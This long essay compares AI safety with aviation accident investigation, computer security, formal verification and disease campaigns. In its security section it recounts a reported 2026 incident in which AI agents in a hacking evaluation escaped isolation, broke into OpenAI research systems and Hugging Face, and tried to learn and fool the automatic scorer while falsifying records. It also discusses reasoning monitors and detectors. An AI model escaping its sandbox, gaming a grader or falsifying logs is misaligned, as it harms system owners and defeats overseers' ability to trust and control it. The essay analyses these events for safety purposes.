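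In October 1935 the B-17 prototype crashed on a test flight, killing two men. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that held the control surfaces still on the ground. Test pilots were among the best in the country, so more training was not an obvious answer. The Army instead gave its crews a written checklist so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

Later changes dealt with how crews talked to each other. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the engines ran out of fuel, and ten people died. Two other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not press him hard enough. Airlines began teaching junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. The number of accidents this training prevented is hard to estimate, because crashes were already rare and most airlines adopted it. All of these remedies made flying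 a job that ordinary good pilots could do reliably, so airlines did not need better pilots.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing failed to apply some of these lessons when it updated the 737 to the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, then do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

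Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise this as a familiar fault in the tail controls and switch off the motor. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's consent, so most pilots did not know it existed. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by simulating the tail movement without the other effects of a bad sensor. In a real failure, the control column also shook, warnings sounded and the instruments showed conflicting readings. A congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, although the company's safety analysis allowed about four.

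On 28 October 2018 the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. Their written report omitted most of the important details. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people.

The Comet engineers had fixed the wrong things because they did not know the cause. After the Lion Air crash, investigators had the flight data within days, and Boeing and the FAA soon knew that MCAS was involved. They told pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor that moves the horizontal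 tail, as pilots had been told to do, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots now practise handling the failure in a simulator, and Boeing could have introduced both this training and the design changes before the first flight.

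Many plans for controlling AI also depend on a person noticing that something is wrong and stepping in. The MAX accidents are a reason to test that person under realistic conditions, with several alarms going off and no warning of what is about to fail. An AI agent that works much faster than its supervisor would leave even less time to react than the pilots had.

### Is safety only ever learned in use?

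Some critics of early AI safety research argue that nobody has ever made a major technology safe before using it. They say people come to understand machines gradually, as they build and operate them, and that predicting how an advanced AI would form its goals and act on them would take almost all the knowledge needed to build one. They conclude that work done far in advance can't achieve much.

Safety work done before accidents can also be valuable. British engineers were worried about cabin fatigue by mid-1952, before any Comet had crashed. That October, a draft rule for military transports called for cabins to withstand 10,000 pressure cycles at one and a third times the working pressure. An ordinary Comet cabin would almost certainly have failed that test, since one tested in a water tank lasted only 3,060 cycles, mostly at lower pressure. One such test on a previously untested cabin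 could have saved the 56 people who died near Elba and Naples. Similarly, seven months before the first reactor ran, physicists had measured the delayed neutrons that make reactors controllable.

A weaker version of the claim is much harder to dispute. No major technology, not even aviation with its enormous testing programmes, has had all its serious dangers removed before people used it. Early research can still remove some of those dangers.

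Aviation also supports the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that protection comes from many imperfect layers. No single invention made flying safe. AI developers could combine better training, monitoring of model behavior, limits on access, and human checks of the model's work. But the layers help most when they fail independently. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor set off the MCAS flight-control software and also confused the pilots who were supposed to stop it.

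### What the method needs

Learning from accidents works in aviation because people outside a crash survive it, however terrible it is, so the method can't help with a first critical try. The Comets that crashed had been through different numbers of flights, so the weakest failed first and people had time to ground the others. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if they are all exposed to the same trigger, they may all fail at once, without an earlier failure to warn people.

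Investigators also need to find causes. AI has one big advantage here, because developers can keep an exact copy of the model that failed and rerun it on the same inputs thousands of times, with no wreckage to recover from the sea. But a record of what a model did doesn't explain why it did it. Investigators at Farnborough could trace the Comet's failure to a crack at a corner, while AI researchers can rarely trace a bad decision to anything so definite inside a model. A fix that removes one bad behaviour may leave its cause in place.

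AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Boeing still sells versions of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, so a lesson about the 737 can stay useful for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Some lessons carry over, since successive models share much of their design, and a company can update every copy of a model in a day. But the 737 MAX shows how a modest change can make a familiar design with a good safety record dangerous. Even a successful method may be too slow. If AI developers start with a 10% risk of catastrophe and halve it every decade, as airlines did with theirs, the risk will still be 5% after ten years.

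### Incident reporting for AI

By late 2026 the AI field had some parts of aviation's safety system. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and took aviation as a model, collects failures mostly from news reports, so it is more likely to record harms that reach the public than near misses inside a company.

Two laws go further. Since August 2025 the European Union has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report certain critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so the law could cover a near miss.

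Neither law created an AI counterpart to the NTSB. Outside researchers have investigated some AI incidents, but they generally depend on the company for access to the model and its records. AI also lacks an established industry-wide channel like NASA's, where an engineer could report a near miss in confidence and engineers at competing companies could read about it. Airlines agreed to share lessons partly because a crash at one airline frightens passengers of every airline. AI companies have some of the same motive, but a full account of a failure may also reveal how a company trains its models.

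## Computer security: defending against an opponent

Airlines can use past accident rates to predict future ones because storms and metal fatigue aren't deliberate. People who attack computers look for the weakest point and can keep exploiting it once they find it. Defenders have kept the main ciphers secure for decades, but they have to patch everyday software every month.

### One harmful input in a million

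Suppose a program accepts a million different inputs and exactly one of them makes it do something harmful. If users choose inputs at random, each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

An attacker can try the inputs in order. At 1,000 a second, he will find the harmful one within 17 minutes, and can then make the program fail whenever he wants. The tester's figure was accurate for ordinary users but almost useless for predicting how often the program would fail under attack.

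Hints make an attacker's search much shorter. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible combinations, and a thief who learns nothing from a wrong guess needs about half a million tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 tries.

The defender has the advantage when an attacker must guess among enough possibilities without any hints. A modern cipher may use a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

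Most programs have more than one flaw, and a developer who counts repairs will think a program much safer than it is until almost all of its flaws are fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its developers fix 90, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten. The attacker will find at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The first 90 repairs lowered the attacker's chances only from near certainty to 65%, but nine more would lower them to 10%.

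This already applies to AI models. A model may refuse 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous requests in a company's test, but someone who badly wants an answer will keep rewording the request. Nobody disputes that such users are opponents, but whether the model itself can be one is more controversial.

### Ciphers and public attack

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Cryptographers can state the goal exactly, which is that nobody without the key should be able to recover the message much faster than by trying every possible key. If someone finds a faster way, others can check the result and agree that the cipher is broken.

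In 1997 NIST, the American standards agency, invited cryptographers to propose a new cipher. It accepted fifteen designs, which the entrants and others spent about three years attacking in public. NIST chose a Belgian design and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects much of the world's internet traffic. The best known attack on the full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key and would still take trillions of years.

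DES, the cipher that AES replaced, dated from 1977 and had a 56-bit key. Critics said at the time that this was too short, a prediction they could make because they could count the possible keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days.

Nobody has proved that the AES cipher is secure. People trust it because many skilled attackers have failed to break it, and that kind of trust can be misplaced. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived nearly five years of public review. The record of ciphers still in use is also a poor guide to how a new cipher will do, because cryptographers drop the designs they break. Public cipher contests are meant to do this filtering, though, so that weak designs are removed before many people depend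 on them.

Programs that use ciphers have been much less secure than the ciphers themselves. According to *The 'Mythos Moment'*, a startup called AISLE used AI models to find 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Some were in code from the 1990s and had been missed by years of automated testing.

AI developers would benefit from a goal as exact as the cryptographers', but two experts could watch the same model and disagree about whether it "does what its users intend, including when nobody can check." Developers can set narrower goals, such as never revealing a particular password, and invite the public to try to make the model fail. But a model that keeps the password may still mislead its users about something else. AI companies also have a reason for secrecy that cryptographers lack, since a published model can be dangerous in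 a way that AES is not, and the company cannot take it back.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Some programmers try to prove mathematically that their code has no flaws. They write an exact specification of what the program should do, then construct a proof that the code does that and nothing else. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which can show only that the inputs someone tried were harmless, a proof covers every possible input.

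The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the rest of the operating system, so one bug in it can expose the whole machine. In 2009, researchers in Sydney finished proving that seL4's code matched its specification. They later proved that, if the owner configures it correctly, the kernel stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports the effort in person-years.

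| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the code matches the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program against the code | 2 |

Proving the code correct took over nine times as long as writing it. About 9 of the 20.5 person-years spent on the proof went into general tools and methods. The team thought it could write and prove a similar kernel in about 8 person-years in total.

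The proof work also found nine-tenths of the known bugs in the kernel's C code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that testing and student projects found 16 bugs, and the proof work then found another 144. Anyone who judged the kernel by its record in use would have missed those 144, although the students had not used it for long and more use would have found more bugs. Many bugs were simple slips, but Klein and colleagues say they were often sufficient to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

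The seL4 project says nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Its developers have found small defects in every kind of code the proof left out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the gaps. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, another 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware are all correct. It also does not cover timing, so an attacker might infer a secret from how long an operation takes. An attacker who has read the list will start with these gaps, which a random fault may never affect.

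At seL4's rate of 8 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 37,000 person-years. The people working for NASA in 1965 could have done that much work in five weeks. The real figure would probably be far higher, because the parts of a large program interact and nobody has written down exactly what Linux is supposed to do. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. Re-verifying seL4 after one large addition took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time already spent on verification.

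AI is making proofs cheaper. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, and estimates that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. But for most of the code, the proofs showed only that it would not crash or misuse memory, and some defects turned up only through tests or human review. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. But people had already worked out which theorems the proof needed, which was a large part of the original work.

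No one can write such a specification for a large language model. Developers might instead verify the software around the model, which controls what files it can open and what machines it can contact. Leveson similarly praised the Canadian shutdown system for being small enough to check and separate from everything else. If this software is sound, developers depend less on the model's good behaviour. However, the software cannot check the advice and code that people choose to take from the model, which are the reason for having the model.

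### Repairing software for ever

Most software has never been proved correct, and its developers fix flaws as people find them. The public list of known vulnerabilities (CVE) gained about 18,000 entries in 2020, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. Early in 2026, forecasters expected more than 50,000 for the year. There is no sign that undiscovered flaws are running out, though the increase doesn't mean that software is getting worse, because there is more of it each year and more people and AI models are looking for flaws.

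Still, developers have nearly eliminated one kind of flaw from new code. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers can often use this to take control. The language Rust has rules that prevent most of these mistakes, and its compiler rejects programs that break them. Google began writing much of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

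*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is too few to establish a rate, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the C and C++ rate would still be a thousand times higher. Attackers have also had longer to search the old code, so the gap may narrow. Google caught the flaw before release, and another safeguard in Android would have prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway. Overlapping safeguards of this kind also protect airline passengers.

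Google gained both safety and speed by using Rust. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and engineers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Boiler owners resisted safety valves that reduced power, but it is much easier to persuade people to adopt a safeguard that also saves work.

Old code still needs repairs, and AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that developers had so far patched less than 1% of the vulnerabilities found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Some well-maintained software did better. The same model found only one vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to the maintainer's post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

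If AI safety is like ordinary software, developers will have to keep finding and fixing faults for as long as people use AI, which is tolerable only while the failures are survivable. An advance like the programming language Rust would be much better, because it would remove a whole class of faults at once. Rust does this for memory errors because its designers could state the rule about memory precisely enough for a compiler to enforce it. Nobody has a comparable rule for deception or for pursuing the wrong goal.

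### The case for optimism from secure software

In *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, cited as a reason for hope that people do sometimes build robust and secure software. If alignment is similar, he argued, it is hard but within reach of large, rigorous and highly motivated teams like NASA's. He added that computer security experts already use similar methods, and that the outlook could improve quickly if they took on part of the problem. He called his list of reasons one-sided, and said he had become somewhat more pessimistic since writing most of it in 2018.

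Much depends on what "similar" means. The successes came when people could make the problem small and state it exactly. A cipher has one function, and seL4's designers left out everything they could so that they could prove the rest correct. AI companies are doing roughly the opposite by making their models more general each year. Bensinger's argument therefore works better for the controls around a model than for the model itself. The nearest precedent for the model is ordinary software, which large, well-paid teams have not fully secured.

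### Can a helpful model be an opponent?

Sceptics say the comparison with security is misleading because a model trained to be helpful is not an opponent. An attacker already has his own aims, whereas developers shape a model's aims through training. A model that merely makes mistakes has no tendency to make them where safeguards are weakest. If that is right, failure rates measured in ordinary use are as good a guide to safety for AI as they are for airlines.

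But the calculation about a million inputs applies whenever something searches for a way past the safeguard, even without malice. A model may do that if training has rewarded it for getting results.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which work through many steps on their own, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these limits and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

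OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mostly hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The scorer did not check what they thought it checked, so the break-in could not improve their scores. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and did not try to confirm the company's own report.

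After agents disrupted an internal service in early July, OpenAI closed one route to the internet and rebuilt the service, but on 8 July agents were back online by another route. A worn part would not have failed in a second way so soon after a repair. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem did not realise what these signs meant.

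### How hostile were the agents?

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator could help.

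These accounts are compatible. For the people guarding Hugging Face, it made little difference whether the intruder was hostile or just trying to get a better score. The agents worked against both the isolation and the scorer, which is enough for the security arithmetic to apply.

The agents behaved much less like opponents of people in general. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to help, which is encouraging, but refusals were uncommon. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their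 task.

The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

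A hundredfold improvement may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose the safeguards reduce the share of agents that would attack outside systems from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one attacks is still 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and they were not independent, because an agent that found a way in could tell the rest. An average rate per agent doesn't show this risk, just as an average failure rate per input doesn't account for an attacker who chooses the inputs.

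OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this was an easier test than a new attack would be. The agents also did little to disguise their plans or reasoning, even while they tried to falsify records of their actions. An AI seriously trying to deceive its developers would have good reason to hide its plans and reasoning too. The incident is strong evidence that a model trained to be useful may search for ways around its limits, but only weak evidence that it would conceal a long-term plan from people.

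Unlike other defenders, AI developers can retrain their opponent. OpenAI, for example, is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If this makes models stop searching for ways around safeguards, AI safety could be easier than computer security. If it only teaches them to search where they aren't monitored, AI safety will be harder, because the opponent will be working inside the company with more and more of the company's own skills.

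## Cancer and smallpox: problems nobody chose

Nobody chose how hard diseases would be to beat. Diseases have no aims, unlike the people who attack computers, but some adapt to a defence. In 1971 the American government set out to conquer cancer the way it had built the atom bomb and landed on the Moon. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. Smallpox was gone by 1980, after a 13-year campaign that cost about $300 million, roughly what the United States planned to spend on cancer research in 1972.

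### A moonshot for cancer

On 22 January 1971, eighteen months after the first Moon landing, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He wanted the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" applied to the disease, according to the National Cancer Institute's page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. The Nixon Library's *War on Cancer Subject Guide* (2023) attributes much of his interest to lobbyists, including Mary Lasker and her foundation.

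In May he set out his reasoning in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971). The new money would bring federal spending on cancer programmes to about $332 million a year. He argued that the management skills that had helped the country split the atom and reach the Moon could now help conquer cancer. He was forecasting from a reference class of big national projects with clear goals, the two most famous of which had succeeded.

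Nixon was more careful than people remember, warning that biomedical research was "notoriously unpredictable" and that the wait might be long. Newsweek's *The War Against Cancer* (1971) also said that no cure was in sight. But according to The Daily Dot, the campaign's advertisements suggested a cure could come by the country's bicentennial in 1976. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* reports that many leading scientists opposed the plan because they feared it would draw attention from other research. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971.

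Cancer research did get the money. A historian interviewed by the Cancer History Project says the National Cancer Institute's budget quadrupled within a few years, and The Daily Dot puts federal research spending since 1971 at over $100 billion, though that figure is now old. No cure followed, but the promises continued. BioEdge's *Looking for a job in cancer research?* quotes Vice President Al Gore saying in 1998 that "the enemy is outmatched", and a director of the National Cancer Institute who in 2005 had a plan to eliminate suffering and death from the disease.

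The Cancer Moonshot, which Joe Biden announced in 2016, had a more modest goal. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian paper on copying the program, describes the goal as halving cancer mortality in 25 years. Mortality would have to fall by about 2.7% a year to meet it, compared with a recent average of 1.5%.

### Deaths and survival since 1971

Older people get more cancer, so a country with an ageing population will have more cancer deaths even if medicine improves. Statisticians correct for this with an age-adjusted rate, the rate there would be if the mix of ages had stayed the same. The figures up to 2015 come from CDC's *Death rates for malignant neoplasms, by sex, race, Hispanic origin, and age*.

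| Year | US cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 198.6 |
| 1980 | 207.9 |
| 1990 | 216.0 |
| 2000 | 199.6 |
| 2015 | 158.5 |
| 2023 | about 142 |

The last figure combines two sources. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) reports that the rate fell by 34% from its 1991 peak to 2023. SEER's *Trends in cancer death rates and frequencies and trends in population* gives the 1991 rate as 215.3.

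The cancer death rate rose for twenty years after Nixon's speech, returned to its 1970 level around 2000, and by 2023 was about 28% below it. That is progress, but anyone who expected another Apollo would have called the programme a failure for its first three decades. The number of deaths has grown with the population. Nixon expected 3.5 million over ten years, an average of 350,000 a year, and the American Cancer Society expects 626,000 in 2026.

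Survival figures look much better, but they can rise without anyone living longer. Five-year relative survival, which compares people with cancer to the general population of the same age, race and sex, rose from 49% for patients diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70. If doctors find it at 67, because he feels ill, he dies within five years. If a scan finds it at 64, he still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor.

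Scans also find tumours that would never have harmed anyone. If 500 of 1,000 patients survive, the survival rate is 50%. If scans then add 500 people with harmless tumours, 1,000 of 1,500 survive, or 67%, although the same number die. *Cancer Statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the Society's report, gives a real example. Survival of pancreatic cancer rose from 4% to 13%, partly because a slow-growing type went from 4% of cases to 10%. Survival is 72% for that type and 8% for the common one, so the change in the mix alone would add about four of the nine percentage points.

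The American Cancer Society accordingly treats mortality as the best measure of progress. Some gains in survival are nevertheless too large to explain away. New drugs raised five-year survival of chronic myeloid leukaemia from 22% to 70%, and most patients can now expect a nearly normal lifespan. Survival of cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body by diagnosis rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%.

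### Less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment

A modelling study estimated what prevented deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) gives the results for each cancer, which we added up to get the totals in the last row.

| Cancer | Deaths prevented | Less smoking | Screening | Treatment |
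|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | – | 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | – | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | – | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | – | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | – | 100% | – |
| All five | 5.9 million | 57% | 23% | 20% |

Better treatment, which is what most people meant by a cure, therefore accounts for about a fifth of the lives saved, and reduced smoking accounts for more than half. American smoking began to fall after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, seven years before the National Cancer Act, so little of that decline can be credited to the search for a cure.

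The five cancers cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and the researchers picked them partly because there are ways to prevent, detect or treat them. They exclude leukaemias and lymphomas, where drugs have done much better. Treatment is also improving. CancerNetwork's *Report Finds Seventy Percent 5-Year Survival Rate for All Cancers Combined* (2026) attributes 174,000 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2019 to better survival among patients at the same stage of disease. Even so, treatment's share would have to be several times larger to match what Nixon's audience hoped for.

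It is also hard to say how much the American campaign mattered. *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries* finds that cancer mortality fell between 2000 and 2020 in all eight rich countries it covers, by amounts ranging from 17% in Japan to 29% in the United States. The other seven countries did not declare war on cancer in 1971 as the United States did, though their doctors used what American researchers found.

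### Why cancer resisted

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases. They all involve uncontrolled cell growth, but they start in different tissues through different mutations, and a drug that works on one often does nothing for another. Cancer cells are also the patient's own, so most poisons that kill them harm healthy cells too.

Tumours also evolve. A tumour the size of a grape has around a billion cells, and they are not identical. Suppose one in a million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills the rest, the tumour becomes too small to detect, and 1,000 resistant cells remain. After 20 doublings there are a billion again, and the drug no longer works.

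Doctors can respond with two drugs at once. If resistance to each is independent, only one cell in a trillion resists both, and there is a 99.9% chance that a billion-cell tumour contains no such cell. Such combinations cured many children with leukaemia. They often fail in other cancers because the tumour is much larger by the time doctors find it, or because one mutation protects against several drugs.

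Something similar can happen when AI developers train a model against a detector. Training removes the misbehaviour that the detector catches, so the model may end up with only the faults that the detector misses. Unlike oncologists, developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the model.

Cancer research differed from Apollo most in how much of the basic science was already known. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) compares several large research efforts and concludes that the successful ones started with the basic science in hand. Physicists understood fission before the Manhattan Project, and Apollo relied on Newton's laws. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, likewise said that NASA had the physics it needed, while cancer researchers still don't have all the biology they need.

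This explanation is probably right, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1971 Nixon told Congress that cancer research might be the field that would benefit most from a large increase in funding. His evidence included the discovery that over 110 viruses could cause cancer in animals, and the National Cancer Institute spent heavily on looking for viruses that cause cancer in humans. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. Anyone who calls for an Apollo programme for AI safety is repeating Nixon's inference, and needs some evidence that what the field knows is more like the rocket equation than the virus theory of cancer.

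The virus research had unexpected benefits. It helped Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop show, within ten years of the Act, that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer. Scientists also learned from it about retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in 1981, and researchers identified the virus in 1983. The first drug against it, approved in 1987, was a compound that chemists had made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. Anyone who needs a particular problem solved by a particular date can't count on unexpected benefits like these.

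### How smallpox ended

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infecting someone with cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught, protected them against smallpox. He did not know what a virus was. His success is an exception to Casadevall and Fang's explanation, since people can find and use a remedy without a theory of why it works.

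The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease still infected more than 10 million people a year. Where nobody was immune, each patient infected about five others on average. If a share v of people are immune, the average falls to 5 × (1 − v). Once v passes 80%, the average is below 1 and the outbreak dies out, just as a chain reaction in a reactor dies out when k is below 1.

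Vaccinating 80% of people everywhere would have been very hard in countries with few roads and clinics. In late 1966 the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine during an outbreak in Nigeria, so he vaccinated the people around each patient. The outbreak stopped before his team had come close to vaccinating everyone. WHO adopted the method, and a hospital cook in Somalia caught the last natural case in October 1977. A laboratory accident in England killed one more person the next year. In May 1980 WHO declared smallpox eradicated.

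Several natural facts made this possible. No animal carried the virus, so it died out once people stopped passing it on. Nearly every patient had an unmistakable rash, and people seldom spread the disease before they were visibly ill, so health workers could find patients and vaccinate those around them in time. Recovery or vaccination gave long-lasting immunity. The vaccine could also survive for a month in tropical heat, though this depended partly on the chemists who developed a way to freeze-dry it.

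Malaria lacks most of these advantages.

| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge outside people | None | Mosquitoes carry it between people; animals matter little for the main types |
| Symptoms | A distinctive rash | A fever like many others, and many carriers feel well |
| Immunity after infection | Usually lifelong | Partial, and it fades |
| Vaccine | One dose, stable in heat | Several doses, needs a refrigerator, and gives partial protection that fades |

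WHO had tried to eradicate malaria first. It launched a campaign in 1955, mainly using the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine, and had early successes. Sri Lanka went from millions of cases in the 1940s to fewer than 20 in 1963. Then it cut back its spraying, and by the end of the decade it had about half a million cases. Elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to chloroquine, and WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Sri Lanka finally eliminated it in 2012, so individual countries can get rid of the disease, but they have to keep watching for its return.

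One missing advantage can be enough to prevent eradication. Yellow fever has had an excellent vaccine since the 1930s, but forest monkeys carry the virus, so it keeps returning to people. Health agencies have also tried to eradicate hookworm, yaws, polio and Guinea worm. Of the seven human diseases they have targeted, only smallpox has been eradicated, though polio and Guinea worm are close. One success in seven is a discouraging base rate, especially since the agencies chose diseases they thought they could eradicate.

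Eradication is a demanding standard, however. Vaccines and treatment have saved enormous numbers of people from diseases that still exist. The seven campaigns are too pessimistic a comparison if AI safety only requires keeping failures rare and small, but a better one if a single surviving failure can destroy everything.

### Why some problems yield to engineering

In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked whether technology could replace social engineering. He argued that inventing something is often easier than persuading millions of people to behave differently. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought made war less likely without making anyone more peaceful. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* notes that he saw quick fixes as relief for urgent problems while people worked on fuller solutions.

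Some of aviation's best remedies fit this description. A wheel-shaped knob on the landing-gear control prevented crashes without making pilots more careful. But the greatest success against cancer came from people changing their behaviour. Cigarette makers sold filters and low-tar brands as a safer way to smoke, and smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply. Deaths fell because people stopped smoking or never started. The equivalent for AI would be companies not building systems they can't control. Far fewer people would have to change their behaviour than with smoking, but they have very strong reasons not to.

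Americans often asked why a country that could land people on the Moon couldn't fix its poorest neighbourhoods. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson answered that the two problems had little in common. NASA had an agreed goal, a feasible technology and one organisation in charge, and almost nobody lost anything if it succeeded. In the cities, people disagreed about what they wanted and nobody knew how to teach poor children well, so better management or more money would not have been enough to repeat NASA's success.

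Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this into three rules for technological fixes in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Nearly everyone supports both goals, and researchers have studied both at length. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) recast the rules as a procedure for screening particular technologies. That is a sensible way to apply them to AI safety, because one method may pass and another fail.

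### Does the technology do the work?

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine works in almost any child, whoever gives the injection. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes them on the success of vaccination in the United States despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". How well a reading method works, however, depends on the teacher, the child and the school. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* summarises their argument that the best approach varies with the setting, so researchers never reach a consensus.

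AI safety probably meets this rule. When a company trains a model to refuse a dangerous request, every copy refuses it, whether or not the user is careful. Improvements also reach customers faster than any vaccine did.

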